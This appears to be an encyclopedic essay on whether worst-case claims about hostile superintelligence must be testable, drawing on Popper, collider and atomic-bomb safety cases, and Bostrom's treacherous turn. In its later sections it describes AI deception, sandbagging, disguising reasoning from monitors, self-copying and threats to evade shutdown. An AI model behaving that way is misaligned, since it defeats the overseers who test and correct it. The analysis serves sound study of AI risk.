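# Worst-case claims about unobserved adversaries, and whether they must be testable

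## The dispute and the ideas it turns on

Some arguments for precaution rest on what a hostile agent would do, although nobody has ever observed such an agent. The best-known case concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. When someone proposes a safeguard, such as an off switch or a computer with no internet connection, the reply is that a superintelligence would find a way around it. Better safeguards get the same reply, and eventually the proposer asks what could ever show that reply to be wrong. Critics take the lack of a good answer as a sign that the reply is worthless, or dangerous, since governments might act on it. Defenders think it is a mistake to insist on a test when the first real test could be the disaster itself.

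In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice an AI that was wiping them out and turn the computers off. By 2023 he too was warning of an existential risk from AI, though mainly through malicious use. The psychologist Steven Pinker's response to the idea of a doomsday computer was "don't build one." Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) addressed both remarks in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Against Schmidt, they argued that a superintelligence would expect people to try to shut it down and would prepare for it. It could store copies of itself in many places, become so embedded in power grids and financial networks that shutting it down would do great damage, or use threats to deter people.

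Anyone can check their answer to Pinker by looking at what developers do. They argued that developers may fail to recognise a dangerous system before building it, and that rival companies may not agree to hold back. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. The answer to Schmidt draws the complaint because it depends on how a machine that nobody has built would behave. If engineers switch off a very capable AI and it stays off, a defender can say that it was not a superintelligence, or that it was biding its time, a possibility that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the treacherous turn.

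### Terms

A worst-case claim describes the most damaging thing an agent or system could do, not what it will probably do. For example, "The cashier with the key to the safe could empty it tonight" is a worst-case claim, and it is true even if the cashier has always been honest.

An adversary is an agent with hostile aims that plans around the defences it meets. A burglar who waits for the guards to change shift is an adversary, but a flood is not, because it does not plan. An unobserved adversary is one that does not yet exist or that nobody has detected, such as an undiscovered spy or a hostile superintelligence.

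A circumvention claim is the claim that a sufficiently intelligent adversary would defeat a given safety measure. One example is the argument that a superintelligence would copy itself elsewhere before anyone reached the off switch. Such a claim is stronger than a worst-case claim because it concerns what the adversary *would* do, not just what it could do. It is also conditional, so a person can accept that a hostile superintelligence would get past any off switch and still doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence, or that it would be hostile.

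A one-shot risk is one that leaves no chance to learn and try again after it first occurs, such as an asteroid impact that killed everyone. Plane crashes are not one-shot risks, because investigators can study the wreck and engineers can change the next aircraft. Swoboda and colleagues hold that if superintelligence threatens human survival at all, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the same view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject it in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

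Finally, a precautionary argument is an argument for acting against a possible harm before anyone has established that it exists or how large it is. A government relies on one when it bans a pesticide because early studies link it to bee deaths, without waiting to learn how many bees it kills.

### Falsifiability

A claim is falsifiable if some observation that could in principle be made would rule it out. The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted a way to tell science from pseudo-science. In *Science*, a lecture about his early work, Popper (1957) recalled the Vienna of 1919, where students were discussing Einstein's theory of gravitation alongside Marx's theory of history and the psychological theories of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. He felt that Einstein's theory differed from the rest and tried to work out how, "knowing very well that science often errs" and that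 pseudo-science may happen upon the truth. He was not asking which theories were true or which ones people should accept.

Popper was troubled that the psychological theories of Freud and Adler seemed to fit everything. He once described to Adler a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it immediately, without having seen the child, and attributed his confidence to long experience of such cases. Popper also imagined a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. Freud's theory could explain the first man by repression and the second by sublimation, the redirection of a drive into something admirable. Adler's could explain both by a need to prove oneself. Popper came to see this flexibility as a weakness, although the theories' admirers considered it a strength. Einstein's theory, by contrast,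 implied that light from distant stars would bend as it passed the sun. Astronomers photographed such stars during the eclipse of 1919, and photographs without the predicted shift would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that a scientific theory rules out certain events, and that a theory compatible with every conceivable event is not scientific.

A single black swan refutes the statement "all swans are white", but no number of white swans proves it, since the next one may be black. One sighting proves the statement "there is a black swan somewhere", but no failed search can refute it, because there is always somewhere else to look. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* makes the same point about unicorns, that not seeing one here does not show that there are none elsewhere. "There is a black swan on this pond" is easy to refute because it limits where to look. A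 circumvention claim is partly like the claim that there is a black swan somewhere, since it implies that some way around the measure exists, and people who search for one and fail may not have been clever enough.

The definition requires only that a test be possible in principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008), Popper's last statements of the idea made falsifiability depend only on a statement's logical form, so a statement can be falsifiable even if nobody can carry out the test. "This superintelligence would disable its off switch" is falsifiable in that sense, because it would be false if the switch worked.

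An unfalsifiable claim can be true. "There is a black swan somewhere" is unfalsifiable, and it is true because there are black swans in Australia. Popper did not regard unfalsifiable claims as meaningless, and he thought Freud and Adler had seen some important things correctly. He also thought that unfalsifiable claims could become scientific. In his view, Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the sun at first made no prediction that could have refuted it, and became scientific once astronomers found ways to test it.

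Philosophers have long disputed whether falsifiability, Karl Popper's criterion, is what distinguishes science from non-science. Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine pointed out that a theory yields predictions only together with other assumptions, so a failed prediction does not show whether to give up the theory or one of the assumptions. Laudan (1983), in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, objected that the criterion counts as scientific the claims of every crank who names an observation that would change his mind, including flat-Earthers, and proposed dropping the word "unscientific". Massimo Pigliucci disputes Laudan's dismissal of the whole question, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem*, most people now working on it agree that Popper's answer fails.

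Popper's reply to Duhem and Quine's difficulty also applies to the off switch. When nineteenth-century astronomers found Uranus straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted, they kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. Popper approved because the supposition led to a new prediction, the position of the planet, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune. He objected to rescuing a theory with assumptions that predict nothing new. By that standard, "the AI you switched off was not intelligent enough" is a fair answer only if it comes with an account of how intelligent is enough and what people will see when an AI reaches that level.

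### Science, probability and action

A person can do at least three things with a claim like Swoboda and colleagues' answer to Schmidt: decide whether to call it science, assign it a probability, and act on it. Each requires different reasons.

Popper's criterion concerns what counts as science and little else. He did not think that evidence could make a theory even probably true, so his view does not support the argument that a claim is unlikely because it is unfalsifiable. Laudan's view does not support it either, because he holds that a claim's testability depends on what it means, while whether it deserves belief depends on the evidence. For example, the claim that the Earth is flat is thoroughly testable but has failed the tests.

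Giving the claim a probability means judging how likely it is to be true. Testability matters to that judgement, but less directly than critics sometimes suppose. An observation that is equally likely whether a claim is true or false gives no reason to change the claim's probability, so a claim that no observation bears on keeps the probability it started with. The difficulty is finding a basis for that starting probability. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, a critique of the habit of quoting odds on AI catastrophe, begins with John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation, but no such records exist for superintelligences. A person can still put a number on the claim as a measure of their own confidence, but if someone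 else's number is a tenth or ten times as large, they have no records with which to settle the disagreement.

Whether to act on a claim depends on costs as well as on how likely the claim is to be true. Suppose a precaution costs C and would certainly prevent a loss L that otherwise happens with probability p. If losses are weighted by their probability, as is usual, the precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C. If the loss is a thousand times the cost, any probability above one in a thousand is enough. This is why people insure houses that they fully expect not to burn down. By contrast, astronomers are confident that the sun will one day swell and scorch the Earth, but nobody is preparing for it because it is billions of years off. The calculation needs a value for p, and a large enough L makes almost any p sufficient, so it matters where p came from. For environmental policy,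 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes preventive measures based on valid but still insufficient evidence of a hazard, which may be legitimate, from those based on no valid evidence at all. Much of the dispute over superintelligence is about which kind of case it is, and in particular whether reasoning from general premises about how planners behave counts as evidence.

Both sides tend to slide from one of these questions to another. Barnett and colleagues call a theory of AI disaster "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about the systems that come before superintelligence. They then call the idea that today's AIs are hiding hostile motives implausible, for the separate reason that no specific evidence points to such motives, and end by calling the case for doom a poor guide to public policy. A reader who misses that separate reason could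 easily think that the charge of unfalsifiability had also settled the questions of probability and policy.

Defenders of worst-case claims also overreach, usually by treating what could happen as what will happen. When Swoboda and colleagues explain why the off switch would fail, they mostly list things that a superintelligence "could" or "might" do, then conclude that people could probably not step in effectively once it existed. These possibilities are good reasons not to rely on the switch, but they don't establish how often it would fail. That depends mostly on the premise that a mind so far beyond ours would anticipate an attempt to switch it off. A related mistake is to think the claim more likely than the arguments justify because extinction would be so bad.

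### The two positions

In the most careful version of their case, critics ask for a theory with evidence behind it, which means one with consequences for machines that people can already study. They don't ask anyone to produce a hostile superintelligence, and Barnett and colleagues explicitly call that demand unreasonable. Without such consequences, critics argue, the same objection can be made to every safety measure, good or bad, so the theory cannot help an engineer choose between two designs. It also cannot be corrected if it is mistaken. Acting on it by stopping or slowing a technology means giving up whatever good that technology would have done. If a sufficiently frightening story were enough to justify that loss, critics add, someone could tell such a story about almost anything.

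Defenders start from premises that they think people can examine today, without having observed a superintelligence. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot reach the goal afterwards, and an agent much better at planning than its keepers will find openings they have missed. Defenders value tests as much as anyone when people can repair the fault after a failed test, but they deny that people could do so with a one-shot risk. They also point out that the proposer's own claim, that the off switch would work against a superintelligence, is untested too, and they hold that the people who want to build the machine should have to support that claim.

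## Four reasons a threat claim may be untestable

A threat claim may be untestable because its wording rules out no outcome, because the adversary it describes doesn't exist yet, because the test would cause the disaster, or because the adversary can fake the result. People call the claim "unfalsifiable" in all four cases, but each case has a different remedy. Bad wording is quick to fix, but when a claim is untestable because no superintelligence exists yet, the only remedy is to build one.

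### Wording that excludes nothing

The easiest way to make a claim untestable is to leave out the date. No number of years without a catastrophe can disprove the claim "AI will cause a catastrophe." Adding "by 2040" would make it testable, because it would be false if 2041 arrived without one. The security researcher Cormac Herley has made the same point rigorously about claims that a computer system is insecure.

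The opposite claim, "AI will never cause a catastrophe", is like "all swans are white" in that one counterexample would refute it, but no number of years without a catastrophe would prove it. This means an optimist can be shown to be wrong, unless the catastrophe kills everyone, but a pessimist who sets no date cannot.

A prediction of disaster and its denial disagree about whether a disaster will ever happen, so quiet years can favour the denial if the pessimist gives a number. Some people argue that a claim and its denial must be equally untestable, so that untestability cannot count against either, but this is true of theories that predict exactly the same observations, because no evidence could favour one over the other. Suppose someone gives equal odds to two views: that no catastrophe will ever come, and that each year brings a one-in-ten chance of one, which would leave survivors.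 The second view gives ten quiet years in a row a probability of about 35%, so after ten such years the person's confidence in it should fall from 50% to about 26%. If the pessimist says only that a catastrophe will come "eventually", nobody can calculate how surprising ten quiet years would be.

The word "could" can also make a claim hard to test. The claim that the cashier could empty the safe tonight is testable, however honest the cashier has been, because a time lock that stays shut until morning would make it false. An engineer has no similar check for the claim that a superintelligence could escape from any computer, because refuting it would mean ruling out every route out of every computer, including routes nobody has thought of. The claim becomes much easier to test if it names one computer and lists the people and machines the AI can reach from it.

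The phrase "sufficiently intelligent" can make a threat claim true by definition. A sufficiently strong person can lift a car, if "sufficiently strong" just means strong enough to lift it. That statement becomes testable when strength is measured another way, such as by how much the person can lift in a gym. Similarly, to make a claim about a sufficiently intelligent adversary testable, its defender has to say how intelligent is enough, using a measure other than the adversary's success against the safeguard.

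The order of the words matters too. "For every safeguard, some level of intelligence would defeat it" allows that a particular safeguard might hold against every AI anyone ever builds, because the level needed to defeat it might be out of reach. "Some level of intelligence would defeat every safeguard" is a stronger claim, and an argument for the weaker one does not support it. Neither claim helps an engineer who wants to know whether a safeguard will hold next year unless it names the level.

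### Nothing of the kind exists yet

Even a precise claim may be untestable because it concerns something that nobody can examine yet. The claim that people could one day harness nuclear energy was already true in 1700, but no experiment of the time could have shown it. Such a claim becomes testable if the thing it describes comes to exist. Until then, studying something similar enough that already exists can partly test it.

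Vojtech Kovarik, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, looked for more cases like this. He wanted truths that almost nobody doubts today but that people in some other time or place could not have tested by experiment or calculation. Heavier-than-air flight did not qualify, even for people in 1000 BC, because they could see birds. Nuclear winter did not qualify either, because scientists can demonstrate it in simplified models that many people accept.

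Kovarik's best example was Newton's theory of gravity, as it would look to people who had spent their whole lives in an underground bunker. They would see things fall, but they would never notice two objects pulling on each other. Newton's theory would seem a complicated way to explain something simple, and they could not check it by watching the moon or the planets. Another participant in the discussion objected that they could repeat Henry Cavendish's experiment, which measured the pull between lead balls indoors. They would probably never think of the theory, but Kovarik wanted to allow for people who reach a theory by reasoning alone, as people did with AI risk. He conceded that the objection partly broke his example.

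Astronomers living about 100 billion years from now are a better example. By then the expansion of the universe will have carried distant galaxies out of sight, and the nearby ones will probably have merged into one. Everything they can see will suggest that this one galaxy is the whole universe, and they will have no way to find out about the billions of others. The comparison with AI is still imperfect, because those astronomers will have lost evidence that people have today, while evidence about superintelligence has not arrived yet.

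Kovarik himself pointed out flaws in his other candidate examples. If the Earth did not exist, nobody could show that physics and chemistry can give rise to complex life, but nobody would be there to ask. People who got their sugar only from fruit could not observe what large amounts of it do to the body, unless someone thought of extracting it from sugar cane. He also considered the claim that had prompted the search, that pursuing almost any goal hard enough guarantees human extinction. He saw two problems with using it as an example: nobody knows whether it is true, and its untestability is not obvious enough.

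These examples cannot show how often untestable claims turn out to be true, because they were chosen only from claims that did.

The discussion led Kovarik to the narrower question of when people are wrong to treat untestability as *evidence* against a claim. He thought this often made sense as a defence against conspiracy theories and motivated reasoning, but that many scientists went too far and ignored anything untestable.

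Whether untestability counts against a claim depends on why the claim is untestable. A person who invents a conspiracy has a motive to make it hard to check, so evasive wording should be more common among false claims than true ones, and a listener who notices it has some reason for doubt. Claims about superintelligence may be untestable because none exists yet. None would exist today whether or not a future one would be dangerous, so the absence of one is no evidence either way. This does not excuse a theorist who could make predictions about existing machines but declines to, which is what Barnett and colleagues complain of.

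### Whether a model can stand in for the missing machine

People often build models of things they cannot examine. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) asked what a model would need to contain to be useful for judging an argument that AI could cause human extinction. They took no position on whether the argument was right.

They explained their method with a story about a rocket. Alice has built a rocket and is sure it will land on the Moon. Bob replies that it is pointing directly at the Moon, which will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. Alice and Bob may not know enough physics to predict where the rocket will go, but they can still tell that some models, such as one in which the Moon stands still, are useless for judging Bob's argument, however accurate they are in other respects.

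Kovarik and colleagues examined the hypothesis that virtually any goal, "pursued to the extreme, will result in the extinction of humanity". The argument for it has four steps. First, people will describe their values imperfectly when they give an AI a goal, because ideas such as happiness are hard to express exactly. Second, an AI with a slightly wrong goal will have reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can turn almost anything into a resource. Third, enough disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their surroundings to live. Fourth, restrictions on the AI will by default fail if it is powerful enough.

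The last step is a circumvention claim, illustrated by a robot whose owners draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could rub out the chalk, persuade a person to act for it, upload a copy of itself to a nearby computer, or discover a way of manipulating people that its owners had not foreseen.

From the four steps they derived four conditions for a useful model, and they added two that would apply to any argument:

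- Ideas such as "human" and "harm" cannot be basic ingredients of the model. If the AI simply chooses between an action called "help" and an action called "harm", the difficulty of describing human values has vanished.
- The AI must be able to change or dismantle virtually any part of the model. Gather Town, a website for virtual conferences, fails because its many parts are inert.
- The model must include outcomes that stand for human extinction. A crash in a boat-racing game might stand for the death of the captain, but that is too little.
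- The model must allow at least one way round restrictions. It could contain other agents or powerful processes that react flexibly to the AI, let the AI copy itself, place the restrictions inside the world that the AI can alter, or include effects that the AI's designer does not know about.
- The people who built or chose the model must have tried to make it reasonably accurate. The rules of chess are an accurate model of a game of chess, but not of a war between medieval kingdoms.
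- A team of outstanding experts must be able to find the AI's near-optimal strategies and prove that they are near-optimal.

The real world meets every condition except the last. Simple puzzles and some versions of poker meet the last condition, but they leave out features the argument depends on. Each of the other conditions makes a model harder to analyse, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model rich enough to judge the argument would be too complex for rigorous proof. In that case, extinction by AI might be "invisible" to current scientific methods, whether or not the danger is real.

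This is a conjecture, since they did not prove that no model can meet all six conditions. They also accept that researchers might split the problem into parts and study each in a manageable model, and that a model that fails only the last condition could still be useful for experiments. Their hypothesis does not predict that anyone will die, because it is about goals that an AI pursues to the extreme and leaves open whether any AI could pursue one that far.

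If the conjecture is right, it weakens one argument on each side. The lack of a mathematical proof that advanced AI is dangerous, which critics sometimes raise, is poor evidence of safety if the models mathematicians can handle are too simple to represent the danger. A simple model in which the AI kills everyone is equally poor evidence of danger if its designer wrote that outcome into the rules.

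### Tests that would be the disaster

Some claims are too dangerous to test directly, even though they are clearly worded and concern things that people could build tomorrow. The extinction hypothesis could be just as dangerous to test, although Kovarik and colleagues worded it loosely and it concerns AIs that may never be possible. They argue that people should not test it unless they are already confident that it is false. They add that even gathering indirect evidence typically requires building powerful AI, which increases any risk that exists. Physicists have faced the same difficulty at least twice, and relied on calculation both times.

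During the Second World War, physicists working on the first atomic bomb wondered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. If it heated the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, or join together, the energy released might make more nitrogen fuse, and the reaction might spread around the planet. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, worried about this for a time, and several colleagues gave persuasive reasons why it could not happen. At the first test in July 1945, the heat and light so startled James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

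The air did not burn, but some of the physicists were thinking about far more powerful bombs. In 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote a report at the Los Alamos laboratory on whether any such bomb could ignite the air. They compared the rate at which fusing nitrogen produces energy with the rate at which hot air loses it as radiation. If the losses are always greater, the burning dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists made the most dangerous assumption wherever they were uncertain, such as that the nuclei reacted as often as their size would allow.

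The energy losses still exceeded the gains. The margin shrank at very high temperatures, but reaching those would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and even then a further effect would drain energy from the hot air and stop the reaction. The worst case had a definite limit, because the size of a nucleus limits how often it can hit another. The three physicists still saw a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way, and they wanted more work done because the argument was complex and its experimental basis poor. In 1979 a fuller calculation by Weaver and Wood, *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, ruled out a self-sustaining explosion in the atmosphere or the oceans under any circumstances. Making the oceans burn would require a twentyfold increase in their deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb of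 20 million megatons.

The question came up again over two particle colliders, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. These machines smash particles together at close to the speed of light, and some people feared that a collision might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others feared a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself, or a bubble of altered space that would expand and destroy everything in its path.

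Here physicists could point to similar collisions that had already happened in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Earth throughout its history without destroying it, and some carry more energy than anything in the LHC. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that these impacts amount to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth alone.

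Ellis and colleagues acknowledged a gap in the comparison. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so anything it creates flies on at high speed and might pass through the Earth, whereas particles in a collider meet head-on and may create something slow enough to stay. To close this gap, they turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole with no electric charge. If such black holes formed and grew quickly, these stars would not have lasted as long as astronomers observe.

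According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), CERN's 2003 safety report relied on the theory that small black holes evaporate almost at once, while its 2008 report relied on evidence from cosmic rays. Ellis and colleagues still expected any black holes to evaporate, but admitted that no experiment had been sensitive enough to find direct evidence of the process. The later report therefore strengthened the case for safety, but it also showed that experts in 2003 had called the danger inconceivable based on a theory that nobody had confirmed by observation.

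### When the safety argument may be wrong

If a calculation replaces a test, people have to ask how likely the calculation is to be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed this with a formula:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not-A)P(not-A)

X is the disaster and A is the claim that the safety argument is sound, so P(X|A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound. A safety report can give only P(X|A), not P(X), because the people who write it cannot fully allow for their own mistakes. The second half of the formula adds the probability that the argument is flawed times the probability of disaster in that case.

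Suppose a report puts the probability of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw in the argument and that, if there is one, the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The probability of disaster is then:

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

That is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The effect grows as the report's number gets smaller. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. Even if the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster given a flaw were each one in a billion, the result would be 10⁻¹⁸, or 10²² times higher.

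One in a thousand is a reasonable guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every paper got the same scrutiny as those in leading journals. Physicists make serious mistakes too. In 1954, designers at Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a fisherman on a Japanese boat.

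A safety argument for the American collider, based on the survival of the Earth and other bodies under cosmic rays, was also flawed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that people will always find that their own planet has survived, even if most planets are destroyed, because nobody is left on a destroyed planet to observe it. They corrected for this with a model of when planets formed and still put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year. By then, the collider had been running for five years with the flawed argument as part of the case for its safety.

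The physicist Adrian Kent had earlier criticised the safety case in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, where he wrote that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarmingly high when the aim is to exclude a global catastrophe. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he then multiplied the published limits on the risk by the number of people alive. One analysis put the probability of a strangelet disaster below one in 50 million, which still allows for an expected death toll of up to 120.

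The hardest number to estimate is P(X|not-A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues imagined that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC and that the chance of a flaw in the argument was one in ten thousand. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had justified a figure that low. A physicist could reply that a mistake in the argument does not make the collider dangerous. It could be harmless for some other reason, so the true figure may be far below 0.15%. The formula cannot settle this disagreement, but it shows that the two sides need to argue about P(X|not-A).

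Critics also worried that the formula would forbid every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues answered that, with no plausible mechanism either way, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out.

Better arguments can lower the risk. If three independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a billion. The safety case for the LHC had roughly this structure. The first argument was that black holes should evaporate. The second was that if they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped charged ones made by cosmic rays. The third was that if they had no charge, dense stars would have revealed the danger. These arguments share some physics, so the chance that all three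 fail is probably higher than the product of their individual chances. Ord and colleagues also recommend having others repeat the calculations, appointing a team to argue that the danger is real, and checking whether the theory correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents.

Physicists could make their calculations reliable because they had well-tested theories, could measure parts of the problem safely in a laboratory, and had billions of years of cosmic rays to study. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligence would behave, and there is no natural record of one to study. An argument that some safeguard would hold against a superintelligence is therefore much more likely to contain a flaw.

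The same correction applies to arguments that catastrophe is likely. Ord and colleagues note that doubts about an argument lower a very high estimate just as they raise a very low one. Suppose someone thinks extinction is 99% likely if an argument is sound and 5% likely if it is unsound. If they give the argument a 40% chance of being unsound, they should put the overall probability of extinction at about 61%.

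### Five claims, sorted by obstacle

The fourth obstacle arises only with an adversary. An AI that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over, so its good behaviour during the test is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. Only evidence that the adversary cannot control would remove this obstacle.

The table gives the main obstacle to testing each of five claims, but some claims face more than one. For instance, an AI that surpassed people in every field might also fake its test results, and testing whether it resists shutdown might be disastrous.

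| Claim | Main obstacle | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| "AI will cause a catastrophe one day." | The wording sets no date. | A deadline |
| "A sufficiently intelligent AI could escape from any computer." | The wording fits every outcome. | A named computer, and a measure of intelligence other than success at escaping |
| "An AI that surpasses people in every field will resist shutdown." | No such AI exists yet. | The arrival of one, or good reason to think that existing AIs resemble it in this respect |
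| "This bomb will ignite the atmosphere." | The test would be the disaster. | Safe measurements of how nitrogen reacts, and a calculation based on them |
| "This AI behaves well only because it knows that people are watching." | The adversary can fake the result. | A test that the AI cannot recognise |

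## Adversaries that could pass the test

One way to test whether an AI is safe is to keep it somewhere it can do no harm, such as a computer with no outside connections, and release it if it behaves well for long enough. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that this test could fail with a very intelligent AI, because a hostile one would have as much reason as a friendly one to behave well until its release.

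### The treacherous turn

Suppose an AI's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it understands that its makers would switch it off if they knew how far it would go. While it is weak, being helpful is the best way to get more paperclips in the long run, because people release helpful AIs and give them more to do. Once it is too strong for anyone to stop, it no longer needs people's trust and starts turning everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. Bostrom called this change in behavior the treacherous turn. The AI's goal stays the same throughout, so there need be no fault or sudden change of aim to detect beforehand.

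Bostrom argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could behave well during a test and badly afterward, just as a restaurant that knows when the inspector is coming can be clean that day and filthy for the rest of the year. Engineers can learn how a new bridge will carry traffic by parking loaded lorries on it, because a bridge cannot hold itself up better on the day of the test.

Machines with nothing like a mind have already passed tests in this way. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovarik, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected an emissions test and switched the engine to a cleaner mode until it was over. People planned that deception, but Bostrom worries that an AI could plan one itself.

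Bostrom warned against picturing the treacherous turn too narrowly. An AI might deliberately fail some of the harder tests so that nobody worries about how capable it has become. It might even let its makers shut it down, if it expected them to build a successor with much the same goal. If they monitored its internal workings, it might realise this and disguise its thinking. Bostrom saw one chance to catch it, in the brief period after it first thinks of deceiving its makers and before it has hidden the thought.

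One of his examples involves no deception at first. An AI has the goal of making its sponsor happy, and for years it can do so only by being useful and pleasant. Then it becomes clever enough to put electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Its earlier good behaviour was sincere, so even a test it could not recognise as a test would not have revealed the danger. Its makers would have needed to test it while it was able to implant the electrodes.

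### Sceptical theism

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), John Danaher, a law lecturer in Galway, compared Bostrom's argument with an argument in the philosophy of religion. He granted many of the claims made by people who worry about AI and wanted to strengthen their case by finding its flaws.

The move is a reply to the problem of evil. An all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God would allow suffering only if some greater good required it. Yet some suffering seems to serve no purpose. The philosopher William Rowe gives the example of a deer that burns in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. Rowe and others infer that such suffering probably serves no purpose, and that God therefore probably does not exist.

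Sceptical theists reject the step from "seems to serve no purpose" to "probably serves no purpose". They argue that humans know little about what goods exist and how they depend on one another. The deer's suffering might therefore serve a good beyond human understanding, and people can't conclude that it doesn't.

Danaher thinks Bostrom rejects a similar inference. People who want to test AIs in a box infer that an AI that seems friendly probably is. Bostrom answers that the AI may have plans that its makers cannot see or fully understand. Both the sceptical theist and Bostrom protect an important belief by pointing to a mind far greater than ours, although the theist does so to explain away apparent evil and Bostrom to explain away apparent good.

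The comparison matters because sceptical theism seems to prove too much. Danaher imagines a walker in the woods who finds a small child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. Almost everyone would say the walker should untie the child and call an ambulance. But a sceptical theist who has no idea which suffering serves a greater good seems unable to tell whether helping would prevent one. Robert Lovering goes further and argues that sceptical theism also undermines every argument *for* God, because all of them depend on some claim about what God would or would not do. Sceptical theists have replies, and Danaher does not judge who is right.

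### Danaher's two arguments

Danaher drew two opposite conclusions about the treacherous turn. One is a reductio, an argument that an idea must be wrong because it leads to absurdity:

1. If an idea commits people to absurd beliefs, they ought to abandon or revise it.
2. The treacherous turn commits people to absurd beliefs.
3. They therefore ought to abandon or revise it.

Danaher supports the second premise in two ways. First, he argues that if an AI can play dumb, then an AI that already exists might be doing so. His examples were Google's self-driving car and Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program. Taking that possibility seriously would mean doubting the inference that a system that has worked safely will continue to, which has served engineers well. Second, he sees the treacherous turn as a version of David Hume's doubt about whether past sunrises give any reason to expect another one,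 a doubt that nobody can quite refute but everyone rightly ignores when making plans.

The comparison with Hume is the weaker support. Hume's doubt applies equally to everything, so it gives no reason to trust a bridge more than a restaurant. The treacherous turn applies only to something with the motive and ability to mislead its testers. An inspector who visits a restaurant unannounced is guarding against that kind of deception, and can do so without sharing Hume's general doubt.

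The point about playing dumb is harder to answer. Bostrom cannot simply reply that Watson was too stupid to deceive anyone, because a deceiver would have faked stupidity. But Watson's makers had more to go on than its quiz scores. They had built it to find answers to questions and knew roughly how it worked, so they had good reason to think it had no long-term plans. That reason is weaker for today's leading AIs, because developers train them on huge amounts of data without designing their inner workings piece by piece. Some of these models have recognised that they were being tested and behaved differently as a result. It is no longer absurd to ask whether a present system is deceiving its testers, although such deception may still be unlikely.

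Danaher's other argument is an *a fortiori*, meaning that if Bostrom's reasoning is right, it supports an even stronger conclusion than his. Danaher does not number its steps, but they are roughly these:

1. To prepare for a superintelligence, people must consider everything that would be possible for it, including things that seem outlandish to them.
2. They can imagine only a small part of what would be possible for it, and perhaps not a typical part.
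3. They therefore cannot tell whether an AI that seems harmless or unintelligent really is, even if it already exists.
4. They should therefore shut down all AI research and hope that no AI has already become capable of a treacherous turn.

Bostrom did not recommend shutting everything down, so on this argument even he is not worried enough. Someone might object that a shutdown would give up the great benefits of AI. Danaher answers that people could not be sure those benefits were real in the long run, since a hostile AI might provide them to win trust. He adds that scepticism about an AI is in one way easier to defend than scepticism about God. If God made everything, everything people see is some evidence of what God intends, but all they see of an AI in a box is its behaviour in an artificial setting.

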